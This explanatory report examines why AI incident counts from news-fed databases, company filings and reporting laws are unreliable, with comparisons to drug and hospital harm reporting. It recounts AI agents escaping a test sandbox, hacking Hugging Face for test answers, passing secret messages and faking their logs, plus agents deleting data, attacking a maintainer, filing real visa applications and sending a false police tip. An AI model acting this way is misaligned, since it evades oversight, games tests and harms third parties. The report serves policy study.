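One person's interests can therefore affect the count. In September 2026 the front page of the AI Incident Database showed two new entries about police officers who had used licence-plate readers to track women they knew. One relied on a news story from 2022, which suggests that somebody had searched for older cases. Another new entry concerned a man who stabbed three five-year-old boys in Zurich in October 2024. It cited a report that, according to the indictment, he had used ChatGPT to plan the attack. The totals for past years can grow as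 such details come out.

The monitor's process is almost entirely automatic, according to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The monitor receives the events that concern AI, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
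3. The models then sort each article separately, and the most common label wins. If two of an incident's three articles describe only a possible harm, the incident becomes a hazard.
4. Another model compares the event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor. If none of them matches, the event becomes a new entry.

The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event.

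In spring 2026 the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which the OECD defines as events that were only potentially harmful. The combined total of 14,530 is therefore not a count of harms. In November 2024 the OECD switched from older machine-learning software to language models for classifying events. It has been reclassifying earlier events in the same way, but until it finishes, comparisons between 2024 and 2025 will mix results from the two methods.

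### Missing cases and repeated ones

Suppose a faulty product harms 1,000 people and newspapers cover ten of the cases. The database records each of the ten three times, for the harm, the lawsuit and the settlement. Journalists also write ten general articles about the problem, and the software wrongly records each as an incident. The database then has 40 entries for ten cases and is missing the other 990. Removing the duplicates and general articles would reduce the 40 entries to ten, but it wouldn't recover any of the missing cases. The OECD itself describes incidents in the media as "only the tip of the iceberg".

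Both errors affected the search for chatbot conversations about self-harm. The OECD monitor had 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after cleaning. Mengesha and colleagues had used the monitor's filters to select US events that involved chatbots or AI-generated content and led to death, injury or psychological harm. An AI model then picked out those that fitted their question. Most of these were reports of self-harm, reports of the resulting lawsuits, or general stories about chatbots' tendency to give dangerous replies.

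The researchers also searched the AI Incident Database and found 12 matches for 2025. Six were individual cases, three were safety tests in which a chatbot had given harmful replies, and three were composite stories.

| Source | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor, all matches | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| OECD monitor, individual cases | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| AI Incident Database, all matches | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
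| AI Incident Database, individual cases | 2 | 6 | 3 times |

Individual cases tripled in both databases, but the counts are tiny and the databases probably share many sources, so their agreement is weak evidence that cases really tripled.

A single entry can also represent thousands of harms. One of the composite stories in the AI Incident Database was about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. An AI model estimated the number of harms behind each of the 12 entries, and the total was between 10,014 and 110,025, almost all from two composite stories. An analyst could use the same 12 entries to report six cases, 12 incidents or more than 100,000 harms.

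The cleaned figure of three cases is almost certainly too low, because news reports leave out nearly all the conversations that went badly but didn't end in a death or a lawsuit. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that there are millions of these conversations.

### Which harms become news

Self-driving cars are one of the few cases where news coverage can be compared with a more complete record. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report collisions within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The state received between 1 and 22 reports each month. The database had at most four incidents in any month, and none in 54% of months.

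The database's figures didn't rise and fall with the state's either. The correlation between the two was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so changes in one series account for only about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Allowing for delays in news coverage raised the correlation to 0.20 at most, which could still be due to chance.

Journalists are responsible for only part of this mismatch. The database also includes crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas that a human was supervising, and many of the collisions reported to the state were probably too minor to deserve a story. But someone with only the database would have missed several shifts in the state's figures, including one in early 2020, when the pandemic disrupted testing.

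News coverage also varies with country and politics. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined English-language articles about AI from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. It used GPT-4o to find 12,385 articles that described negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into seven kinds of risk. Social, economic and environmental risks appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles but only 25.1% of the Israeli ones. The least common category, which includes over-reliance on AI and loss of human autonomy, appeared in 9.3% of all articles, so a database built from news is likely to contain few cases of dependence on chatbots.

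In the United States, discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 24.9% of those from left-leaning ones. The two groups also covered different kinds of cases. For example, right-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots biased against conservatives, while left-leaning ones wrote about mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour. Volunteers who read different groups of outlets would therefore probably submit different incidents.

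Differences between countries could partly reflect real differences in harm, which the study did not measure independently. Differences in harm explain the political differences less well, because these outlets all serve the same country. The sample also leaves out most paywalled articles, and the researchers could download only 17.5% of the articles on their final list.

The press also moves from one subject to another. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024), a study on the AI Incident Database's blog, grouped the database's reports by topic. Accidents with robots were prominent until about 2018. Attention then moved to problems with wider social effects, such as predictive policing, and later to generative AI, after the release of ChatGPT. Coverage of robots fell sharply, but the study can't show whether robot accidents did, because it includes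 only stories that reached the database. The database also took in fewer reports in 2022, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a problem with data collection. They conclude that nobody can work out the total number of AI incidents from the database.

OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and some come and go. A theme's share can shrink while its harms increase. If stories about privacy rise from 100 to 150 while stories about deepfakes rise from 100 to 450, privacy's share of the combined total falls from 50% to 25%.

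### Attention and familiarity

In a conference talk, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents in its monitor was rising, but that incidents made up a stable share of all AI-related news events. If journalists write twice as many stories about AI and the same proportion concern harm, the number of incidents doubles, whether or not AI is doing more damage. But the stable share doesn't show that AI is as safe as before, because the amount of AI news is a poor measure of how much people use AI.

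News coverage and incident databases can also amplify each other. Abraham and colleagues describe how a post on the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* ran a headline about deepfake fraud on "an industrial scale" and credited it to a study. The database, which is built from news reports, had itself become news, and this could prompt more people to notice and report such frauds.

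Familiarity has the opposite effect, because newspapers cover a type of harm less once it is no longer new. The lawyers in the Avianca case made international news in 2023 for citing court decisions invented by a chatbot, which hardly anyone had heard of happening before. The hundredth lawyer to make the same mistake may not appear in a local paper. If newspapers cover eight of ten such cases in the first year and 25 of 500 five years later, a database built from their reports will show the count roughly tripling while the actual number of cases grows fiftyfold.

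These effects make it hard to tell whether AI has become safer per use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares incidents in the AI Incident Database with what businesses spend on access to AI models. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled while spending grew 25-fold, so incidents per dollar fell by 91%. The paper describes this and similar ratios as consistent with AI becoming safer per use. But the ratio would also fall if coverage declined, which the paper suggests has happened. If the share of harms that reached the database fell to about one-eleventh of its earlier level, that would account for the whole decline in incidents per dollar. A fall that large may be unlikely, but nobody has measured the share.

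### Searching public posts instead

Some researchers have tried to avoid relying on journalists' choices about what to cover by searching users' online posts directly. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for cases of AI systems scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that their users or developers didn't intend. They also included related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction to stop.

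They searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting deception or shock, and included an image or a link to a chat.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search terms | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a fast AI model considered possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
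| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

The AI Incident Database had captured only a small fraction of these incidents. Most harms were minor or reversible, but in one case a coding agent deleted a system that held two and a half years of students' work. In the highest-scoring incident, an agent proposed a change to a widely used free software project. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him.

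Most of the evidence is weaker than in that case. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counted, so a threshold of 6 would have left only 182. False alarms are also a serious concern because so few posts qualified. If the stronger model wrongly passed just 0.2% of the 183,420 posts, that would account for about 370 of the 895 that qualified. The researchers compared the model's scores with those of human experts and found good agreement, but on only 52 posts, far too few to rule out an error rate that low.

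The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, almost five times as many. The number of posts that passed the first filter grew only by a factor of 1.7, so more talk about scheming can't easily explain the whole increase. But several new AI agents came out during those months, so exposure probably grew as well. Users may also have become better at posting convincing screenshots.

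This method replaces the biases of newspapers with those of X. X's users include many programmers and AI enthusiasts, so coding agents are probably over-represented and medical or government systems under-represented. Employees often can't post their company's conversations. Some screenshots may be fake, and some apparent scheming may be simple incompetence, such as an agent deleting the wrong files by mistake. The method also finds only deception that a user noticed, so it misses AI systems that successfully hid their actions.

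### What the databases are good for

Mengesha and colleagues argue that incident databases give a lower bound on the number of harms, since the true number can't be smaller than the number recorded. They think this works for most kinds of harm even when a database overcounts some incidents, because it misses so many others. The argument is strongest after someone has cleaned the data. Three separate cases of self-harm establish a minimum of three, but a set of 77 matches may contain fewer than 77 actual cases.

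One good case can be enough to warn others about a kind of error. An entry from September 2026 describes Rebecca Green, an Australian patient whose medical record falsely stated that she used psychedelic mushrooms. AI software that transcribed her appointment had reportedly added the claim. The entry can't show how many medical notes contain invented claims, but a clinic that reads it learns that they can happen and what to check for.

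Individual reports can also show changes that the counts obscure. The database's monthly totals for self-driving cars were almost useless, but Abraham and colleagues identified three turning points in California by reading the reports. These were Waymo's first recorded incident there in 2016, a 2022 incident that showed its competitor Cruise had arrived, and the 2023 accident that led Cruise to withdraw. Recognizing such turning points takes some knowledge of the industry, and the researchers already knew how events had turned out.

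The founders of the AI Incident Database hoped that developers would learn from one another's failures, as airlines do. Richards and colleagues accept that it has largely failed at this, because news stories rarely explain what went wrong technically. They argue that it is more useful as a record of how companies, victims and lawmakers respond. In their analysis of 962 incidents, many cases in which a large technology company had both built and run the system drew little or no formal response. Deepfakes by unknown creators led to the strongest demands for new laws. Organisations harmed by AI also seemed to get more substantial responses than individual users did, but this finding is tentative because only 48 incidents had a recorded response from those involved.

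A larger study covers more kinds of response. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, took one news article for each of 9,705 entries in three databases. The third database, AIAAIC, also accepts events that could have caused harm, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). The researchers used a language model to classify the responses in 6,893 of the entries. They had to add four categories to an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk: corrections and restrictions, legal action, financial measures, and avoidance or denial. At least one of the four appeared in more than three-quarters of the classified entries in each database.

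These figures describe what newspapers reported, and a company may not have done what it announced. A single article also can't cover everything that follows an incident, since a lawsuit may take years. Newspapers are probably more likely to cover a harm if it leads to a lawsuit, which would make legal action look more common than it is.

Companies could supply much of the technical detail that news stories lack. In 2023 the editors of the AI Incident Database began recording public statements from the developers and operators involved, and invited companies to submit their own accounts. Only 5.8% of the incidents added between then and March 2025 had a statement or account of this kind.

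## Why do people and companies not report the AI harms they know of?

A company that reports its own failure to an incident database gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it. It gets nothing in return, whereas an American pilot who reports a mistake can get immunity. Nobody has measured how much underreporting this and other obstacles cause across AI. Researchers have measured underreporting for medicines, because regulators have asked doctors to report suspected side effects since the 1960s.

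### How many drug reactions go unreported

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. The studies used other kinds of surveillance to estimate how many reactions had occurred, then compared the estimate with the number reported. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had gone unreported, and in the middle half of the studies the figure was between 82% and 98%. Serious reactions went unreported only slightly less often, with a median of 85% across 19 studies that each looked for a particular serious reaction to a particular drug.

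The 94% includes reactions that doctors never suspected the drug of causing, as well as those they suspected but did not report. Suppose 100 patients react to a drug, and their doctors suspect it in 30 cases and report six. A researcher checking the records would find that 94% of the reactions went unreported. But of the 30 cases the doctors suspected, they did not report 24, or 80%. Reminders to report would not have added the other 70, because the doctors did not suspect the drug.

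*Determinants of Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Lopez-Gonzalez, Herdeiro and Figueiras, 2009) reviewed 45 studies of why health professionals don't report these reactions. Ignorance, meaning the belief that only severe reactions need reporting, was a factor in 95% of the studies. Other factors were lethargy, which includes lack of time (77%), fear of looking foolish for reporting a suspicion (72%), and the belief that a single case adds nothing to medical knowledge (67%). A 2023 update again found that ignorance and lethargy were the most common factors.

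Reporting rates can be much higher than this. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA. Most of the reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. The rate is probably also high because nobody blames pilots for these collisions.

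### Why people keep quiet about AI

The simplest reason is that, outside a few fields such as self-driving cars, no law requires them to. A clinic that finds an AI-invented sentence in a patient's notes can correct it without reporting it.

Someone who wants to report an AI harm may have nowhere to do it. Wei and Heim point out that the FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. A person misled by a chatbot can press a feedback button, but only the company receives that feedback. If the chatbot runs on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the model's developer may not hear of the problem. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) therefore call for reporting to cover every company in the supply chain.

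Fear of liability is strongest at the companies that know the most about AI harms, and it deters them from reporting. A useful report explains what failed, when engineers found out and which safeguards fell short. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. The founder of the AI Incident Database thinks safety data collection is likely to stall unless companies bring their legal and engineering departments closer together.

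Reporting also takes time, and most of the benefit goes to other companies and their users. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that companies that volunteer information will attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. In July 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Meta has since disclosed its own incidents, so its earlier silence was poor evidence that it had none.

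Some people know of a harm but have agreed not to discuss it, for example in a victim's settlement or an engineer's employment contract. Others don't think the event counts as a harm to report, just as hospital staff often don't count harms they regard as routine. A programmer whose AI agent deletes a folder may restore it from a backup and think of the incident only as lost time.

Others expect nothing to come of a report, and California's law gives members of the public some reason to think so. They can confidentially report a "critical safety incident" through the same Cal OES portal as AI developers. But the state must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's, according to the text on the legal site Counsel Stack.

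### What companies tell their investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose an AI risk in their filings if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested how well these filings match the harms in incident databases. They used a language model to sort 9,001 incidents and the risks described in 18,229 filings into the same 24 types. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare a company's filings from before and after the event.

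| Did the filings mention this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |
| Before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Filings by Google's parent company, Alphabet, mentioned that type of risk before and after the incident. That same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, but the filings did not mention that type of risk.

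Company filings covered 67% of incidents in which a system failed or was attacked, but only 2% of those involving disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable information or the concentration of power. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies leave out the second kind because the harm falls on the public at large, so hardly anyone can make the company pay for it.

Companies now mention more types of risk. The share of incidents whose type they never mentioned fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But mentioning a type of risk is much easier than admitting that something went wrong. In a checked sample of matches between incidents and company statements, almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 of 1,901 cases (1.7%).

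The 1.7% isn't a rate of lawbreaking, because Alphabet, for example, has no duty to mention one misleading image in Google's search results that won't matter to its investors. The incidents in the study were already public, mostly through the press, so it can't show how many harms only the companies know about. It also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which had more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

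### The legal duties in December 2026

Laws written specifically for AI mostly put the duty to report on developers. They differ in what has to happen first:

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers it | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
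| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring | A serious incident | At most 15 days after becoming aware, or 10 for a death and 2 for some large-scale incidents | National regulators |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the largest general-purpose ones | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
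| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | The same as in California | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | A new state office, DIGIT |
| White House demand, October 2026 | AI developers | An incident involving their models | Immediately | Federal officials |

Under the EU AI Act, serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Article 55 of the act has applied since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds reporting deadlines of two to 15 days after the developer learns that its model was involved, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

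Article 73 covers many more everyday harms, such as discrimination in hiring. Draft guidelines from September 2025 also include indirect harm, as when a doctor acts on an AI system's faulty analysis. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, in most cases until December 2027. Article 73 would then have little to apply to before that date.

California has a much higher threshold than the EU. A critical safety incident must be one of four things:

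- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this results in death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

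If a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state may share them with lawmakers or the federal government, and from January 2027 it must publish an anonymized summary each year. New York's act is due to take effect in January 2027 too. Illinois has passed a law with the same definition of an incident.

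The federal process is newer and less settled. In October 2026, a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and put a defence official in charge of designing a way for them to do so. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. Hoefer explains that the practices cover any significant action that an AI agent takes without instructions and that gets past its operator's controls, even if it affects nobody outside the company.

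An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model used the real State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. This looks like an incident under the federal practices, but it probably would not qualify as one in California because nobody was hurt.

### The breach of Hugging Face

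California's law faced its first big test in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally stop them. It confined the models to a "sandbox", a system with no direct internet access. AI agents running on these models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that could fetch software from outside, and used the flaw to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data, to look for the answers to the hacking test.

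About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, which drew on an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. The agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI said the agents were its own. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Yet OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity as early as May.

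On 10 August an official from the Office of Emergency Services told state lawmakers that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out three of the four categories of reportable incident. KQED reported that the law also excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the exclusion applies, because it covers only tests designed to provoke deception, and this test was designed to measure hacking.

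In July, they also thought it unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The faked logs, which became public in late August, make deception much more likely. The remaining obstacle is the need to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which a developer may not be able to judge before someone has investigated. Arnold and Llerena object that a reporting law exists to produce this kind of information, so it shouldn't require it in advance.

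OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from the research institute GovAI. But EU rules don't require an outside investigation. OpenAI chose to let METR and Redwood investigate, and it limited what they could examine. They examined the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July and agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded.

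In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to another incident, the hijacking of a German website in May. California sued OpenAI on 16 November (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI had made 27 of them public, according to Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026). If both figures are right, OpenAI had disclosed at most about a third of the incidents it knew of, though many of the others may have harmed nobody.

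OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In November, the state published recommendations that include broader incident reporting, but these are not yet law.

### Near misses, safe harbours and stored logs

GovAI recommends that reporting duties cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Under such a rule, OpenAI might have had to report an escape from the sandbox even if the agents had never attacked anyone.

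One objection is that regulators would receive too many trivial reports to handle. Suppose a developer's agents carry out 10 million tasks a month and try to cross a forbidden boundary in one of every 10,000. That company alone would file 12,000 reports a year. The FAA had records of more than 15,000 close encounters near Washington and still missed the pattern. California will have to decide which reports to look at first. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the state's law, treats this as one of the main choices ahead. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine less urgent events into periodic summaries, which would also make patterns easier to see.

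Legal exposure is harder to deal with. GovAI wants governments to try out safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly, but this protection could make it harder for victims to win compensation. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely both help an industry learn and hold companies accountable, because the threat of a fine discourages candour. They suggest a separate system for each purpose. In 2023, Shrishak proposed that the AI industry copy aviation's confidential, non-punitive system for reporting near misses. If the protection covered only near misses, no victim would lose a claim. But companies, like pilots, gain little from immunity when they have broken no rule, so a safe harbour would probably work best alongside a duty to report.

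GovAI also wants rules on which data developers must preserve. The faked logs in the OpenAI case show why an agent shouldn't be able to edit its own records. The federal practices include tamper-resistant logs, but following the practices is voluntary. Storing more data costs money, and storing customers' conversations also puts their privacy at risk.

None of these duties applies to an event that nobody has noticed. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of about two months, but nearly all of it came before Anthropic knew about the tip. Even a 15-day reporting deadline would have made little difference, because it would have run from late September. A deadline that runs from discovery can also give a company a reason not to look too hard for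 incidents.

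## How much harm do hospitals miss when they rely on staff reports?

Hospitals also depend on people to notice a harm and decide it is worth reporting. But researchers can check how well this works, because hospitals keep detailed records of most patients' tests, medicines and symptoms. They can search these records for injuries caused by medical care, then count how many the staff reported. AI companies can search stored conversations in a similar way.

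### How the Global Trigger Tool works

Reading every page of a patient's record takes a long time. A trigger tool is a list of clues that tell a reviewer where to look for a possible harm. The best-known one is the Global Trigger Tool, which a US non-profit, the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), developed in 2003. Griffin and Resar (2009), in *IHI Global Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events*, explain how a hospital should use it:

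1. Every two weeks, the hospital picks 10 completed records at random from adults who stayed at least 24 hours. These patients must have left more than 30 days earlier, because a return to hospital within 30 days is one of the clues.
2. Two reviewers, often nurses, search each record separately for clues such as a fall, a blood transfusion or an order for an antidote. They spend no more than 20 minutes on each record.
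3. When they find a clue, they read the notes from around that time to see whether medical care injured the patient. If it did, they rate the severity, from temporary harm to death.
4. The two reviewers compare their findings and agree on a verdict. A physician then goes through their summary with them and has the final say.

Suppose a reviewer sees that a man on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, received vitamin K. Vitamin K reverses warfarin's effect, so he may have had too much of the drug. His lab results show that his INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, was 7. Doctors usually aim for 2 to 3 in patients on warfarin, and a value above 6 is another clue on the list.

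Neither clue is a harm in itself. If a doctor had spotted the high INR and given vitamin K before the man bled, the reviewers would record no harm. But the nursing notes mention black stools, a sign of bleeding in the gut, and he needed a transfusion and three more days in hospital. The reviewers therefore record a harm from medication that prolonged his stay, and the physician confirms it.

The staff who treated this man might not have filed a report, because bleeding is a well-known risk of warfarin. The reviewers count the bleeding anyway, since the tool includes every unintended physical injury from medical care, whether or not anyone could have prevented it. It excludes psychological harm and, as far as possible, harm from a lack of treatment, such as a stroke that happens because nobody treated the patient's high blood pressure.

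### Three methods on the same patients

*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of finding harm among 795 patients at three large American hospitals. In the first, a team of reviewers used the trigger tool on all the records. The second relied on staff reports, and the third used software to identify harms from discharge codes, which hospitals assign to each patient's diagnoses and treatments.

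| Method | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | All harms | Harms that were permanent, required life-saving treatment or contributed to death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger tool | 161 | 92 | 101 | 354 | 26 |
| Discharge codes | 13 | 13 | 9 | 35 | 5 |
| Staff reports | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The "ten times" in the title comes from comparing the trigger tool with discharge codes. Reviewers using the tool found almost 90 times as many harms as staff had reported. The researchers had chosen hospitals with well-established safety programmes, so neglect doesn't explain the gap.

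The three counts add up to exactly 393, which the study gives as the total for all three methods combined. They also add up exactly at each level of severity. Either no two methods found the same harm, or the researchers counted some harms twice or credited each shared one to a single method. The main text doesn't explain which. (AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, describes the 393 as the result of an expert review of the records, but Classen and colleagues carried out a full review at only one hospital.)

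The number of deaths suggests that some harms may have been counted twice. The trigger tool and the discharge codes each identified four harms that contributed to a death, for a total of eight, but the study's percentages imply that only about six of the harmed patients died. Two different harms can contribute to the same death, so this doesn't prove double counting. Any double counting would barely change the main result, since staff reported 1.0% of the harms if the true total was 393 and 1.1% if it was 354.

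At Hospital A, a separate team read all the hospital's records on the patients in the study, including those from other visits. The trigger tool identified 94.9% of the patients this full review found had been harmed, discharge codes identified 5.8% and staff reports identified none. A broader set of discharge codes identified 46.6%, but also wrongly flagged about one in ten unharmed patients.

These figures are shares of patients, so they may overstate the share of harms found. A patient who had a fall and two infections counts as identified even if the reviewers noticed only the fall. The 0% for staff reports applies only to Hospital A, since staff at the other two hospitals reported four harms.

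IHI partly funded the study, and all its authors had ties to IHI, so it matters that other researchers have found similar gaps. *Comparing rates of adverse events detected in incident reporting*, by Hibbert, Molloy and colleagues, reviewed studies from six countries covering 22,589 records. The trigger tool detected more than ten times as many harms as the reporting systems, according to Macquarie University's *Incident rates may be severely under reported*.

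*Adverse events identified by a trigger tool as indicators of patient safety* (Pierdevara, Porcel-Gálvez and Eiras, 2025) reports that reviewers at a Portuguese hospital centre found 564 harms that occurred during hospital stays, while staff had reported 50. But 165 of the 564 were uses of physical restraints or returns to hospital within 30 days, which Griffin and Resar treat as clues to investigate rather than as harms. Excluding those, the reviewers still found about eight times as many harms as the staff reported.

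### What hospitals knew about their own harms

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has studied national samples of patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Its reviewers look for harms in the patients' records, then check whether the hospitals knew about them.

HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) found that staff reports had captured only 14% of the harms. Another 25% were of kinds that staff commonly reported but hadn't reported in those cases. Staff hadn't considered the remaining 61% reportable. Reporting every harm of the kinds they normally reported would have raised the share captured to only 39%.

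The follow-up, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), traced 299 harms among 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018. Hospitals responded about 266 of these harms (89%). According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events*, they had captured 94 of those 266 (35%) and missed 49%, and it was unclear whether they had captured the other 16%. They therefore missed between 49% and 65% of the harms they responded about.

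Staff reporting may have hardly improved despite the fall from 86% to 49%, because the two studies measured different things. For the first, HHS OIG collected and checked hospitals' incident reports. For the second, it relied on hospitals' answers to a survey conducted about five years after the harms, and it also counted as captured harms that hospitals had found in other ways. Hospitals had found 54% of the captured harms by reviewing medical records and 40% through real-time monitoring of patients.

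Hospitals said they hadn't considered the event a harm in 46% of the missed cases, and that recording it wasn't standard practice in another 18%. Advisory Board notes that they were as likely to miss severe harms as temporary ones, which counts against the idea that serious harms will surface anyway. Of the 48 captured harms with enough information, hospitals had investigated only 17 and made improvements after 11.

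Hospitals often didn't report harms they knew about, even when the law required it. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 harms they had captured, but they reported only five. With so few cases, the share reported nationally could be much higher or lower than a third.

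Some hospitals misunderstood the rules. One didn't report a bowel infection because it believed the patient had arrived with it, but HHS OIG's physicians found that the infection developed more than three days after admission. In another case, a patient died after a five-day delay in surgery for dying intestinal tissue. The hospital couldn't confirm whether it had told the state, and HHS OIG counted such cases as unreported.

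Hospitals also reported seven of the 79 captured harms that they had no duty to report. Outside bodies therefore heard about 12 of the 266 harms, or less than 5%, though HHS OIG didn't count confidential reports to patient safety organisations.

### What record reviews miss

Record reviewers can find only what somebody wrote down. If a new blood pressure drug makes a patient faint in the bathroom and the patient tells nobody, the record won't show it. Classen and colleagues note that researchers who observe care directly find more harms than those who read the records later. Because of the 20-minute limit, reviewers also can't fully search long records, which often belong to the sickest patients.

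Missing information also makes the tool's sensitivity look better than it is. Suppose care harms 100 patients, but the records show harm to only 80 of them. If a full review finds all 80 and the trigger tool finds 76, the tool's measured sensitivity is 95%, but its true sensitivity is 76%. Classen and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals have no accepted gold standard for detecting harm. Their full review was more thorough than the trigger tool, but it also relied on written records.

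Gutiérrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson (2025), in *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients*, reviewed 100 studies and found that the Global Trigger Tool had an average sensitivity of 86.6% and an average positive predictive value of 54.5%. So nearly half of the patients with a clue in their record had suffered no harm. Chart reviewers read further to rule out these false alarms, which takes time. The averages come from only about 10 of the 75 studies that used this tool, because the rest didn't report these figures.

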